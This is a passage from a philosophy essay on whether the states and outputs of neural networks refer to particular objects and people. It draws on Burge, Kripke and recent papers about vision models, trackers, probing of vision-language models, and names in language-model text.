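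On a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is a perfect score, VGGT scored 83.0% and people scored 78.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. DINOv2-Large, which was trained on unrelated single images and supplies VGGT's first stage, scored 28.5%. Because each trial had three options, these scores correspond to about 89%, 86% and 52% correct answers. VGGT's confidence also predicted which trials people would find hard. People were right 92.5% of the time on trials where VGGT separated the matching pair most clearly, and 63.0% of the time where it did so least clearly.

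This is good evidence that some networks can match shapes across viewpoints about as well as people can. The result for DINOv2-Large suggests that training on many images is not enough to give a network this ability. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) notes that researchers have rarely measured how consistent such networks' features remain when the camera moves.

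However, the test distinguishes objects only by shape. If the third picture had shown an exact duplicate of the first object, VGGT would presumably have had no basis for choosing it. Burge and Burge also warn against treating neural activity that correlates with something as a perceptual representation of it. Bonnen and colleagues turned the confidence values into a choice themselves, so their result doesn't show that VGGT uses those values to treat two views as views of one object.

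The evidence about lighting is weaker. In *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 155 models that accept both images and text on more than 200 tasks based on the psychology of constancy. Some tasks concerned colour under different lighting, such as a white wall that looks darker in shadow. Average accuracy was 59% for colour, 58% for size and 72% for shape. Overall accuracy ranged from below 20% to above 90% for the best models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models have replaced these and may do better, because a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of about ten percentage points on the colour tasks.

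A model might answer that a wall is white only because most walls in its training data were white, so right answers don't establish constancy in Burge's sense. Sun and colleagues similarly ask whether the models are genuinely insensitive to changes in lighting and distance, or whether their training data covered enough conditions.

Burge might deny that a network perceives even if its perceptual constancy were perfect. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that perception must occur in the psychology of an individual. Burge thinks some arthropods perceive, so the individual doesn't need to be intelligent. But a program that labels pictures on a server may not be an individual in the relevant sense.

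Even if a network with enough constancy has attributives, it would need something that applies them to a particular, as the word "that" does in "that mug". Any conclusion about what plays this role is again an inference from Burge's work.

### How people keep track of identical objects

Psychologists have studied an ability in human vision that might play this role. In an experiment by Pylyshyn and Storm, people watched identical items on a screen. A cue marked some of them as targets, and then all the items moved independently. People could keep track of the targets even though they looked the same as the rest.

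Pylyshyn explains such abilities with *visual indexes*, which work like fingers kept on several moving objects at once. An index picks out an object without describing it and lets the visual system return to that object for more information, which an object file can then store.

Raftopoulos and Müller (2002), in *Deictic Codes, Demonstratives, and Reference*, use this research to argue that people can refer to an object without describing it. They distinguish *individuating* an object (picking it out as one persisting thing) from *identifying* it as a house or a mug. To individuate the targets in the experiment, the visual system must follow each one's path through space and time, because all the items share the same colour and shape and the targets don't stay in one place. It can do this without any concept of what the target is. If individuating an object is enough to refer to it, reference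 doesn't depend on a description of the object's features.

Raftopoulos and Müller also want to avoid a regress. If a thought refers to a house by means of a mental picture, we can ask what connects the picture to that house, and a further representation would raise the same question. They think only a causal process that doesn't itself need interpretation can stop the regress. When you fix your eyes on the house, for instance, the house itself affects what your visual system processes next.

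The experiment shows that the visual system does not single out a target by a description of its appearance. General content may still be involved, because following a target's path requires information about relative position and direction of motion. Raftopoulos and Müller say that the visual system uses this information without forming beliefs about it. Burge could accept that and still hold that attributives such as "body" guide the reference. On both accounts, something besides a description must connect the visual system to one target rather than its duplicate.

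### Image classifiers

An image classifier starts with a grid of pixels. In a typical design, early layers respond to edges and colours at each place in the picture, and later layers respond to larger patterns such as handles and rims. The final layers combine information from the whole picture into one score for each label, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score.

If two mugs are side by side in a photograph, the classifier outputs "mug" only once. Its final state contains nothing that could stand for one mug and not the other.

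The middle layers are more promising, because some of their activations depend mostly on the left side of the picture and others on the right. Burge describes human visual perception as an array of attributives that are each applied in a demonstrative-like way, so one could compare the activations for the left side to "that mug", said of the mug on the left. But training rewarded the classifier only for correct labels, and the label is the same whichever mug the network responds to. Training therefore did not give these activations the function of distinguishing the two mugs, and the classifier has at most an attributive, without anything that applies it to a particular mug.

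### Face recognition

A face-recognition system first has to *enrol* people. An engineer runs the network on a photograph of Judy, which produces a list of numbers $g_{\text{Judy}}$, and stores this list in a database next to her name. When a camera at a gate later photographs someone, the network turns the new picture into another list, $p$. The system then computes the similarity between $p$ and each stored list, for instance as the cosine of the angle between them,

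$$s_i = \frac{p \cdot g_i}{|p|\,|g_i|}.$$

If the highest similarity is above a fixed threshold, the system reports the name that goes with it. Suppose the threshold is 0.6, Judy's record scores 0.82 and every other record scores below 0.4. The system then reports "Judy" and opens the gate.

The list $p$ and the stored record are both candidates for a singular element here. The list comes from the person at the gate, and the record comes from the person whom the engineer enrolled. They correspond to the object file and the long-term file in the example of recognising Pierre. A match has roughly the content "that person is Judy", which can be false even if the two faces look exactly alike.

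The network itself supplies only general information. It turns any face into numbers that describe how the face looks, and enrolling Judy doesn't change its weights. Burge points out that people, too, can recognise someone by sight, even a favourite film villain, only by attributing shapes and other simple properties. The record is connected to Judy by how the engineer made it, and it is in the database, outside the network. So if anything here refers to her, it is the whole system or the people who run it.

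### Trackers

A tracker follows objects through a video. In a common design, a network finds the objects in each frame and draws a box around each one. The tracker gives every new object a number and predicts where it will be in the next frame. It then assigns each object's number to the new box that best matches the prediction.

Suppose a tracker has assigned the number 7 to a car that is 100 pixels from the left edge of the picture and moving 5 pixels to the right per frame. The car then disappears behind a lorry for ten frames. The tracker keeps the number and updates the car's predicted position, which reaches 150 pixels by the time a car emerges at 152. Because this is close to the prediction, the tracker assigns the number 7 to the new box.

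The number that the tracker assigns to a car is plausibly a singular element. It doesn't describe the car, and the same number could have been assigned to a bus. Like a visual index, it stays with one object through changes in position and appearance and through a short interruption. The tracker also stores and predicts positions, which resembles the short-term memory and anticipation that Burge thinks always accompany perception. General content still guides tracking, because the network must first identify something as a car, and the prediction relies on how cars usually move.

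As with face recognition, the number that identifies each tracked object is often outside the network, in an ordinary program that processes the network's bounding boxes. Other trackers learn to pass information about each object from frame to frame inside the network, so the network's own state could have the function of following one individual.

### A question about the shape above the green square

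A vision-language model receives a picture and a text and answers in words. To answer "What shape is above the green square?", it has to find one object among several. The network in *Show me the cup* does this by comparing the phrase in the query with a separate list of numbers for each object and outputting the position of the best match. A vision-language model usually has no built-in list of objects, so it has to mark the relevant one in some other way.

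In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) found such a mark. They examined Qwen 2.5 VL 7B and InternVL3 8B, which divide a picture into patches and have separate activations for each patch. They put the question before the picture so that the text could affect how the model processed the patches.

Most of the pictures contained three simple shapes, no two with the same colour or form. Each question asked how many shapes had a certain property, whether any did, or what was above, below or beside a given shape. Song and colleagues called the objects a question was about "referents" and the others "non-referents".

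Song and colleagues first trained linear probes to predict from the activations for an object whether it was a referent. For Qwen, the probes did little better than chance in the early layers and were most accurate in the middle to late layers. They stayed at chance when the researchers left out the question or replaced it with a list of the objects in the picture. So the signal the probes detect depends on what the question asks, and mentioning an object isn't enough to produce it.

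Song and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this information. They compared the activations for the same object when a question concerned it and when it didn't, and averaged the differences over many pictures to get a direction they called the "reference representation". They then added this direction to the activations for an object or subtracted it from them.

One picture had a red circle on the left and a blue triangle on the right, and the question was about the object to the left of a green circle. Subtracting the direction from the red circle and adding it to the blue triangle should make the model describe the triangle. In the counting task, adding the direction to a second shape should change the answer from 1 to 2.

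They tried this on 1,000 examples that Qwen had answered correctly. Without intervention, Qwen was right on 94% of the counting questions, 89% of the yes/no questions and 99% of the spatial ones. The interventions changed the answer as intended about 60% of the time for counting and nearly always for the other tasks. Random directions of the same length did consistently worse. A direction from one kind of question usually worked for the others too, but the direction from spatial questions didn't transfer well to counting. Directions from the simple pictures also worked on 100 photographs of ordinary scenes.

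In later layers, after the mark appeared, the activations for the relevant object also represented its colour and shape more strongly. When Song and colleagues froze those activations to prevent this, the model favoured the correct answer less.

This is strong evidence that the models select objects and use the selection in their answers. But a "referent" in this study is any object that fits the question, so the word means something close to what philosophers call satisfaction. If someone replaced the red circle with an identical one, the new circle would be the "referent" for the same reason. For Burge, an occurrence refers to the particular it picks out in its context, and two circles that fit the same question are still different particulars.

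The mark could still be part of a singular element in Burge's sense. The same direction works for a heart, a triangle or a wine glass, so it carries no information about which object it marks, just as the word "that" is the same whatever you point at. But it matters where the mark occurs. When it occurs in the activations for the blue triangle, the model describes the triangle in the picture, which caused those activations. The mark can occur on two shapes at once, but Burge also allows plural forms such as "those Fs".

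On another interpretation, the mark is just another attributive, with a content like "relevant to the question". The model would then describe whatever has this property. The interventions fit both interpretations. To distinguish them, researchers could show a model a video with two identical shapes, mark one at the start, and let the shapes change places. If the mark followed the shape without relying on a description, it would work much more like a visual index.

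Most of the pictures also did not show a physical object. A computer had drawn the green square, so the model could at best refer to a shape in an image. The photographs, however, recorded light from a real wine glass or bottle.

### Twins and unseen swaps

Judy's identical twin Trudy walks up to the gate. Her picture has a similarity of 0.80 to Judy's record, so the system reports "Judy" and lets her in. This is clearly a mistake, because the record came from Judy. If the record were only about people with a certain kind of face, the report would be correct, since Trudy has that kind of face. Letting Trudy in would still be a mistake if the database contained only the number 4017 instead of Judy's name.

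A classifier that outputs "woman" for each of two identical twins is correct, because the label is true of both. A tracker can tell the twins apart as long as it can follow their paths. If they walk behind a pillar together, their appearance won't show which is which when they come out, and the tracker may swap their ID numbers. A vision-language model can answer a question about "the woman on the left" by using her position, but if the twins change places between two photographs, the same phrase refers to the other twin.

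Suppose mug A travels along a conveyor belt and passes behind a box, where somebody swaps it for mug B. B comes out at the expected time, and the tracker gives it A's number. From then on, light from B determines the tracker's bounding boxes, but the stored record began with A. Plausibly, each new bounding box is about B, the older record is about A, and the tracker wrongly treats the two mugs as one.

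Engineers who evaluate trackers count it as an error when a number passes from one individual to another. By that standard, the numbers have the function of following individuals and not just paths. This counts against the objection that the tracker made no mistake because its number was never about A and only stood for whatever moved along that path.

If the tracker follows B for another hour, almost all the information in the record will come from B. By then the number might refer to B, or it might not refer to either mug in particular. There is no obvious moment when the reference would change. A person watching the belt would face a similar problem, so it isn't unique to machines.

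### Generated faces and old photographs

An image generator can produce a realistic picture of a face that belongs to nobody. A face-recognition network given this picture still produces a list of numbers, but there is no person for the list to be about. Burge's account of hallucination fits this case, so if the network's state has a singular element at all, that element fails to pick out a person.

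The generator learned from photographs of many real people, so those people are among the remote causes of the picture. That doesn't make it a picture of any of them, unless the generator has reproduced one of the photographs almost exactly. The generated face might happen to resemble Judy's closely enough for the system to report her name, but she still wouldn't be the subject of the picture, just as Trudy isn't the subject of Judy's photograph.

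The answer changes if someone prints the generated face and holds the sheet in front of the camera, because a real, bounded object now reflects light into the lens. On Burge's account, a state caused by that light could refer to the sheet and wrongly attribute being a person to it. The camera might even produce exactly the same file as before, and the network would then perform the same computation both times.

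In the last case, someone photographed mug A ten years ago and later smashed the mug, and a classifier processes the image file today. The delay doesn't seem important in itself, since light from a star can take thousands of years to reach your eye. But the network didn't exist when the camera took the picture, so one might deny that A ever affected the network through a sensor. The file would then be more like a record somebody else made, and A would meet only the weak causal condition.

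It would be odd for the age of the file to decide whether the network's state is about mug A. Even a network with its own camera processes stored data, perhaps only milliseconds old, and no particular length of delay changes the kind of link it has to the mug. The delay is more relevant to whether the network perceives anything. Burge ties perception to short-term memory, anticipation and the guidance of action, and a program that labels archived images may have none of these. A state of that program could still be about mug A, just as your thoughts can be about someone in an old photograph whether or not looking at it counts as seeing them.

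## Names in the text of language models

A language model that learns only from text is connected to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, as it is to Gödel, only through the people who wrote about him, so Peano could meet only the weak causal condition. Suppose the model prints the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." If the name refers to Peano, the sentence is false, because Gödel proved this. If the name refers to nobody, it is hard to see how the sentence could be true or false.

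Whether a name in a model's text refers to a particular person matters to anyone who checks what the model writes. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy imagine a generated biography of Peano that contains both truths and errors. Readers who call the errors false have to assume the text is about Peano.

### The ants and the text message

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) adapt an example from Hilary Putnam. Some ants crawl through the sand at a picnic and leave a trail that happens to look like a sentence about Peano. Meanwhile, your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. Luke has said something false about Peano, but the ants haven't said anything, although you could read a meaning into their trail.

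Luke's description of Peano fits the wrong man, as in Kripke's story about Schmidt, because the only sentence he has read about Peano wrongly credited Peano with Gödel's proof. His message is still about Peano because, unlike the ants, he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

Sceptics think that a model's output is more like the ants' trail. Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, describes a comparison by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who imagine a superintelligent octopus that eavesdrops on people on land. It learns to imitate their use of "coconut" perfectly, but it has never been on land, so they argue that it doesn't know what the word means. Mandelkern and Linzen could answer that Luke has never met Peano either. Their own argument goes roughly as follows:

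1. A speaker can use a name to refer to someone without having met that person or having true beliefs about them.
2. It is enough that the speaker belongs to a speech community whose use of the name traces back to that person in the right way.
3. A model's training text comes from such a community.
4. So if the model belongs to the community too, its word "Peano" refers to Peano.

Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that a language model belongs to a speech community. They think the ordinary way chatbots converse is some evidence that it does, and they consider two reasons for doubt. One is that members of a community may have to be able to draw the usual inferences, such as "this is a tree" from "this is an elm". That shouldn't be a problem for a language model, which learns connections between words more readily than anything else.

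The other reason is that members of a linguistic community may need certain intentions. Requiring Luke to intend to refer to whoever fits his beliefs would be too strong, because his word would then refer to Gödel, which it doesn't. A weaker requirement is that he intends, perhaps without ever thinking about it, to use the name as his community does. Young children plausibly meet this requirement, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model can.

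In one thought experiment, Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends the messages he composes in his head. If he learns to write to people in a fairly normal way, most of us would accept that his word "Peano" refers to Peano. The case is good evidence that this kind of isolation doesn't prevent reference. It is weaker evidence about language models, because Izzy has a human mind and can intend to use words as his correspondents do.

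Leighton observes in *Do LLMs Speak?* that theories built around human speakers often seem ill-suited to systems that write fluently without a human kind of mind. This is a fair worry about the concept of a speech community, because nobody has had to decide before whether something could talk like a member without being one.

### How training could pass on a name

Koch tries to show that names in a model's output refer even if the model has no beliefs or intentions. He starts from Kripke's chains of use and asks when speakers must intend to preserve a name's reference, and what this intention is for.

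People usually utter names automatically, so Koch thinks it would be too much to require a fresh intention each time. Once someone has learned a name, it keeps its reference as long as they don't intend to use it differently. But learning the name requires something more, since otherwise anybody who made the right sound would join the chain. Koch's argument then has these premises:

1. The names in the training text refer, because the people who wrote it belong to chains that lead back to the bearers.
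2. A new user joins a chain by picking up a name from it, if something ensures continuity between earlier uses and the new user's own.
3. People ensure continuity through an intention, while for a model the training does it, because engineers build models to apply words as the training text does.
4. A model without intentions can't have a conflicting intention that would break the chain.

He concludes that "Barack Obama" in a model's output refers to Obama. He extends the argument to words for kinds, such as "water" and "money", which he thinks people also introduce using examples and then pass on.

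Some causal theorists reject Kripke's version because names can change their reference by accident. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, and a misunderstanding turned it into the name of the island. Gareth Evans proposed that a name refers to the main causal source of the information speakers associate with it. The information speakers now associate with "Madagascar" comes mostly from the island. Koch suggests that a model's counterpart to this information is its stored statistics about the words that surround the name. These statistics come from texts by people whose information came from the island, so on Evans's theory the model's "Madagascar" could also refer to the island.

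The third premise of Koch's argument is the most doubtful. In Kripke's example, a speaker deliberately names an aardvark "Napoleon," and Koch points out that a model can't decide to do that. But a user can write, "My aardvark is called Napoleon and he isn't eating." If the model answers, "Napoleon may be too warm," the name surely refers to the aardvark, if it refers to anything, even though the training text alone would have connected it to the emperor.

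Koch can accommodate this, since he allows a chatbot to pick up a name from a user's message and use it with the same reference within the conversation. There are then two possible chains behind the model's use of the name, one through the training text and a much shorter one through the user. Continuity with earlier uses doesn't determine which chain this occurrence of "Napoleon" continues. One also has to know the token-level causes that made the model print the name on this occasion.

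### Whether a word's history is enough

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) argues that a word's causal history can't by itself ground its reference. He relies on the view that we explain why one thing happened and not another by citing a difference between them. Suppose that John gets paresis, a disease that develops in about one in ten people with untreated syphilis, and that José doesn't. If only John had untreated syphilis, that explains why he got paresis and José didn't. If both had it, we need another explanation.

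The history of "water" explains why the word refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, since there was no XYZ around when people on Earth began to use it. But that history doesn't rule out oxygen as what the word refers to, because every sample of water contains oxygen, which has therefore been part of the word's history too.

Ostertag considers whether deference to experts could help explain reference without mentioning beliefs or abilities. Chemists might use "water" only for pure samples of H₂O, and other people might use the word as chemists do. But chemists also call ordinary drinking water "water", and even in the laboratory they count different samples as water for different experiments. Anyone giving such an explanation would have to show how the rest of us defer to the right uses and not the others.

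The same difficulty affects names. When Peano's parents named him, his left hand was there too, and everyone who later met him also encountered the hand. The history of the name "Peano" therefore doesn't explain why it refers to the man and not the hand. A natural explanation is that his parents intended to name their son.

Mandelkern and Linzen could reply that the parents' intention settled whether "Peano" names a man or a hand for everyone who came later. Luke doesn't have to decide this again, and perhaps a model doesn't either. If so, Ostertag has shown that a word's history is not a complete theory of reference, but has not ruled out that a model can inherit reference from people who have already established it.

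His other objection is about inheritance. A list of causes leaves out the intentions that Kripke requires at each link in the chain. Ostertag accepts that if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require people to defer to earlier usage, then nothing in principle prevents model outputs from referring, but he doubts both. Koch would say there is a third possibility, that training can play the same role as the intention.

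### Grammar, purposes and intentions

Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, agrees with Koch's conclusion but thinks there is an easier way to reach it. He borrows the philosopher J. L. Austin's notion of a *phatic act*, which is the act of producing words as words of a language, in a way that is sensitive to its grammar. Someone who knows no Swahili can perform one by saying "Mbwa anabweka", aware that the first word is a noun and the second a verb, and the sentence still means that the dog barks. Dust that happens to settle in the shape of the same letters does not form words.

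Green argues that language models perform phatic acts because they are sensitive to grammar, and that words in a phatic act keep their ordinary meaning. On this view, names in a model's output refer as usual. Green's argument would also cover words like "not" and "every", which Koch's doesn't, because nobody introduced those words by naming something.

Green also doubts Koch's claim that models apply words "in just the same way" as their training texts. Models learn statistical patterns over lists of numbers, and people probably don't. A person can look at a beach ball and call it red, or apologise, but on Koch's own assumptions a model can do neither. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that he meant only that engineers design models to continue people's use of words, by whatever mechanism. Someone who cannot apologise or give warnings can still refer to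 people by name.

Koch then argues against the alternative. Someone whose cough happens to sound exactly like "go" has not uttered an English word, even if their English is excellent. Koch concludes that a phatic act requires an intention to produce words of a certain language, and he and Green both assume that models can't have such an intention. He also imagines making up the name "Buguhajorishka" without knowing that someone has that name. He would not be referring to that person, however good his grammar is.

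The made-up name is a strong objection to the idea that grammar is enough. Green might answer that "Buguhajorishka" wasn't a word of Koch's language when he uttered it. But presumably it would become one through Koch getting it from people who use it for that person. Green would then need something very like the chain he wanted to do without.

The objection about intentions is less convincing, because Koch himself allows training to replace an intention. If training can make a model's "Obama" continue our use of the name, it is unclear why it can't also make the model's sentences count as English. A cough isn't a word, since it has nothing to do with the English language, but a model's output is related to English.

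Koch's example has a counterpart in language models, which sometimes invent citations. Suppose a model cites an article by "Tobias Wrenfield", combining a common first name with a surname it has produced from fragments of other names. No such author exists, but a dentist happens to have that name. The citation isn't about the dentist, because the model's use of the name doesn't derive from anyone's use of it for him. So a name in a model's output can look ordinary and still fail to refer.

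Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) take the most pessimistic view in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that outputs need certain kinds of intentions behind them to have literal meanings, and that models can't plausibly have the right kinds. They reject the externalist reply that deference can take the place of intentions. Deference seems to be something a speaker does, so anyone who defends that reply has to explain how a system without intentions could defer to anybody.

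Model outputs can be useful even if this conclusion is correct, because people can learn from marks that have no linguistic meaning. A ranger, for example, can tell from tracks in the snow that a fox has passed. Similarly, a model's output might be good evidence about Peano because it depends on what reliable people wrote, even if it isn't literally a statement about him. The name may still refer to him, but the output's usefulness is not enough to show that it does.

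The intentions could also belong to someone other than the model. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's claim that a model's names continue human chains of communication, but argues that the model's outputs still have meaning and truth-value because of the intentions behind its design. Similarly, a digital clock showing 14:05 gives the time, correctly or incorrectly, because its makers designed it to do so, even though nobody intended it to show that number at that moment.

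The clock's makers knew what the digits were for, but a model's makers may never have heard of Peano. At most, they meant to build something that uses names as English speakers do. If this is enough for "Peano" to refer to Peano, the model's design explains why its output counts as English, and the practice of English speakers determines whom the name refers to. The account would still depend on the word's history, but the model would no longer be part of that history as a speaker.

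Grindrod (2024) argues in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that we should decide whether model outputs have meaning by using theories of linguistic content rather than theories of mental content. He uses theories such as Evans's account of naming practices and Ruth Millikan's account of the functions of words. Evans distinguished a name's producers, who know its bearer and supply information about him, from its consumers, who rely on what others pass on. Almost everyone alive today is only a consumer of the name "Peano", and a model could be one too.

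For Millikan, a word's function is what explains why people keep reproducing it. "Peano" has survived because it has helped people communicate about Peano, and copies that exist because of this success have the same function. A model's "Peano" is plausibly such a copy. On Grindrod's view, words, unlike thoughts, depend on a language that already exists, so a model's outputs can be meaningful even if the model doesn't meet the conditions for having thoughts. A critic could still insist that a consumer of a name must intentionally take part in the practice of using it.

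### "I", "here" and two men called Aristotle

Baggio and Murphy object that names and words like "water" are unusually favourable examples. It is much less clear what the history of "democracy" or "love" leads back to, and they think it leads to concepts rather than things in the world. Other words, such as "I", "here", "now" and "us", need a speaker in a particular situation.

Training could pass on the referent of "Gödel" along with the name, because almost everyone who wrote it in the training text referred to the same man. This would not work for "I", because everyone who wrote it referred to themselves. If a model inherited all those referents, its "I" would refer to millions of people. It can only inherit a rule, roughly that "I" refers to whoever produces the sentence.

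When a chatbot prints "I can't open that file", the producer that "I" refers to might be the network, the program running it for this user, or the company's product. Baggio and Murphy also consider the character the model simulates in the conversation, but they think neither the model nor the character occupies the sort of space that "I" and "here" require. The computation may also be spread over several buildings.

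However, public conventions can sometimes determine what such words refer to without a speaker present. On a map marked "You are here", "here" refers to the place where somebody put the map up. When a chatbot prints "Here are three recipes", the word refers to a place in the text, as it does in a cookbook. But people may not have settled on a convention for a chatbot's "I" yet, in which case there is no fact about which of the candidates it refers to.

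Green discusses training text in which "Aristotle" sometimes refers to the philosopher and sometimes to the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. He thinks the name is then ambiguous in the model's output, as it is for us. The context usually makes clear which man is meant, for instance when the passage is about Aristotle's doctrine of the four causes. In other cases there may be no fact about which man is meant.

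Asking who best fits the rest of the sentence works well for readers interpreting a name, but it is a risky account of what determines reference. Suppose a model prints, "Aristotle, who wrote about ethics, owned a large fleet of oil tankers." The first description fits the philosopher, and the second fits Aristotle Onassis. If the name refers to whoever fits best, reference again depends on satisfying descriptions, and the Gödel and Schmidt case counts against that view. Human speakers avoid the problem because they usually have one of the two men in mind. For a model, the closest equivalent may be whichever use of the name in the training text caused it to print the name here, and both uses could have contributed.

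Baggio and Murphy's deeper objection is that words never refer. They agree with P. F. Strawson that people refer, by using words. The ants' trail and Luke's message contain exactly the same letters. Baggio and Murphy say the difference is in the reader, who suspects an intention behind the message but not the trail.

That seems wrong when the reader is mistaken. If a fault in the phone network had produced the message by chance, you would still think Luke had told you something about Peano, but he wouldn't have. So the difference between a real message and an accidental one can't be only in the reader's mind.

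They still want to be able to call a model's statements false, so they suggest that an output can be *about* a subject even though neither the model nor its words refer to anything. On this view, a generated summary of physics papers is about electrons in the same sense as a human summary would be. This is plausible for electrons, which are a kind, but harder to apply to an individual who shares his name with someone else. To judge whether "Peano taught in Bologna" is true, we have to know whether it is about the mathematician or another Peano who did teach there. Whatever connects the sentence to one of them would serve much the same function as reference.

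### A library that coins a name

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the view that a language model, like a library, is a technology for transmitting what people have written. On this view, which they call *bibliotechnism*, a model's outputs have meaning only derivatively, as a photocopy does.

An obvious objection is that photocopiers reproduce whole pages, while models print sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald defend bibliotechnism with the help of *n-gram models*, a very simple kind of language model that chooses each word according to how often it followed the previous few words in the training text. Suppose we train one that looks back only one word, and that the training text has just two sentences:

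> Peano taught logic in Turin.
>
> Gödel studied logic in Vienna.

The model starts with "Peano" or "Gödel", each with probability 1/2. After "Peano" it always prints "taught", then "logic", then "in". It has seen "in" followed once by "Turin" and once by "Vienna", so it chooses each with probability 1/2. The probability of the sentence "Peano taught logic in Vienna" is therefore

$$\tfrac12 \times 1 \times 1 \times 1 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14.$$

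Nobody wrote this sentence, and it differs in meaning from both originals. But every word in it comes from a sentence in which a person used it meaningfully, and their order follows patterns in what people wrote. So it is natural to say that the sentence is about Peano and is false, even though nobody would say a table of word frequencies has intentions.

Mandelkern and Linzen summarise the idea as follows. A model's words refer because they are causally sensitive to whether its training data is intelligible. If the two training sentences had been meaningless strings, the model would have printed meaningless strings, whereas the ants would have left the same trail whatever anyone had written. On this account, a model's words can refer even if the model doesn't belong to our speech community.

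A new name for a new individual is much harder to explain. Suppose a user describes a stray cat in her garden and asks for a name. The model prints, "Let's call her Brindlewick. Brindlewick is probably hungry." The second sentence seems to be about that cat, and it is false if the cat has just eaten. But no one had used the name for this cat before, so the model can't have inherited the name's reference from the training text. Lederman and Mahowald call this the *novel reference problem*.

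One explanation is that the model intended to name the cat. Lederman and Mahowald connect this to *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions exactly when attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. An interpretationist could say that the model has these attitudes without claiming that it is conscious.

Koch also allows that a model could in principle introduce a name by giving a description, and that users could then adopt the name. But he replaces intentions with training, which ensures that a model continues existing uses of a name. This doesn't help with the cat's name, which has no existing use.

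A defender of bibliotechnism could also argue that "Brindlewick" gets its referent from the user's perception and a rule of English, without any intention in the model. Suppose a weather office's computer gives each new storm the next name on a list. The name refers to the storm as soon as the computer assigns it, because the forecasters set up a rule. Similarly, by a rule of English, the words "let's call her", which the model inherited from people, indicate that the next name will stand for the individual under discussion. Here that individual is the cat that the user saw and described.

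This seems to work for the cat, but only because a person singled her out first. Suppose instead that a model receives a table of ten years of measurements from underwater microphones. It outputs that all the calls at one unusual pitch come from a single whale, which no person had noticed, and it names the whale "Osmund". A causal route runs from the whale to the name through the microphones and the table, much as one ran from Neptune to Le Verrier. But Le Verrier was a thinker who could decide what to name. Someone who takes the model to be a library has to say either that "Osmund" refers to nothing until a biologist adopts the name, or that a description in inherited words can fix the reference of a new name although nobody means it to.

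### Public words and internal states

Almost all of these arguments concern *semantic reference*, which is what a word refers to as part of a public language. *Speaker's reference* is what a speaker uses the word to refer to on a particular occasion. Green's neighbour points out a wolfhound and says, "That deerhound is beautiful." She is referring to the wolfhound, although the word "deerhound" applies to another breed. Mandelkern and Linzen set aside whether a model itself refers to anything. Koch has some sympathy for the view that a model always refers to what its words refer to, but doesn't argue for it.

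A word can refer to something even if nothing inside the machine that prints it does. When a station departure board shows "Kyoto", the word refers to the city because of how people use it, not because anything in the board's wiring represents Kyoto. The same can be true of a language model. The two-sentence model contains only records of which word followed which, so if its "Peano" refers to Peano, that is because of the people who wrote the training text.

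So even if Koch is right about every name that a large language model prints, it doesn't follow that any of the model's activations are about Peano. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion, if correct, wouldn't show that none are. The number that a tracker assigns to a car may pick out that car without belonging to any public language, and the same could be true of a state inside a language model. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) discusses the separate problem of whether training on text connects such states to the world at all.

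Burge allows that people can depend on others for their reference, which may support the optimists. Someone who misunderstands everything a birdwatcher says may still be thinking about the bird the birdwatcher sees. Similarly, a model with many false sentences about Peano could still refer to him by depending on the people who knew him. This extension to language models is an inference from Burge's account, not his own claim.

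But the listener in Burge's case already has a thought, part of which has the function of picking something out, and the birdwatcher supplies the referent. If a model had an internal state with that function, perhaps involving an entity feature for Peano, the people who wrote about him might supply its referent in the same way. The names a photocopier prints also depend on other people for their reference, but the photocopier has no internal state with that function.

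## Whether training on text connects internal states to the world

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) points out that even if a model's words inherit their reference from people, we still need to know what kind of internal organisation lets that reference guide the model's behaviour.

In the final version of their paper, which appeared in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model's internal states can be about things outside language, independently of the meaning that human interpreters project onto them. They don't claim that language models understand anything or have minds, and they count a model's outputs as meaningful only because meaningful internal states help to produce them.

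### From symbols to vectors

The name "vector grounding problem" alludes to the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Looking up one string of characters leads only to more strings, so the learner never gets from the characters to the things they stand for. Harnad thought that computer programs of the time were in the same position, because they manipulated symbols by rules and had access only to more symbols.

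Language models compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of the symbols that programmers chose arbitrarily for earlier systems. Training gives similar vectors to words that people use in similar contexts. But similarity to other vectors doesn't obviously make the vector for "dog" about dogs, so Harnad's problem applies to vectors too.

Researchers use the word "grounding" in several senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five, and a model's internal state for the word "dog" can illustrate them.

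| Sense of grounding | What it connects the state to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory representations, such as a stored image of a dog |
| Relational | Representations of other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | Facts about dogs in a database |

"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding explains how internal states can be about the world, because other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. Harnad's solution was sensorimotor grounding, but a stored image also needs something to make it an image of dogs. Words like "and" may be an exception, since their meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow.

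Coelho Mollo and Millière use "referential" broadly, for whatever connects representations to "entities or properties". Reference to a particular is only one case, so a state for redness could have referential grounding as much as a state for Paris.

### How a state gets a function

Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, and a state inside a system can carry information about its causes in the same way. For the state to represent something, the system must also use the information, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong.

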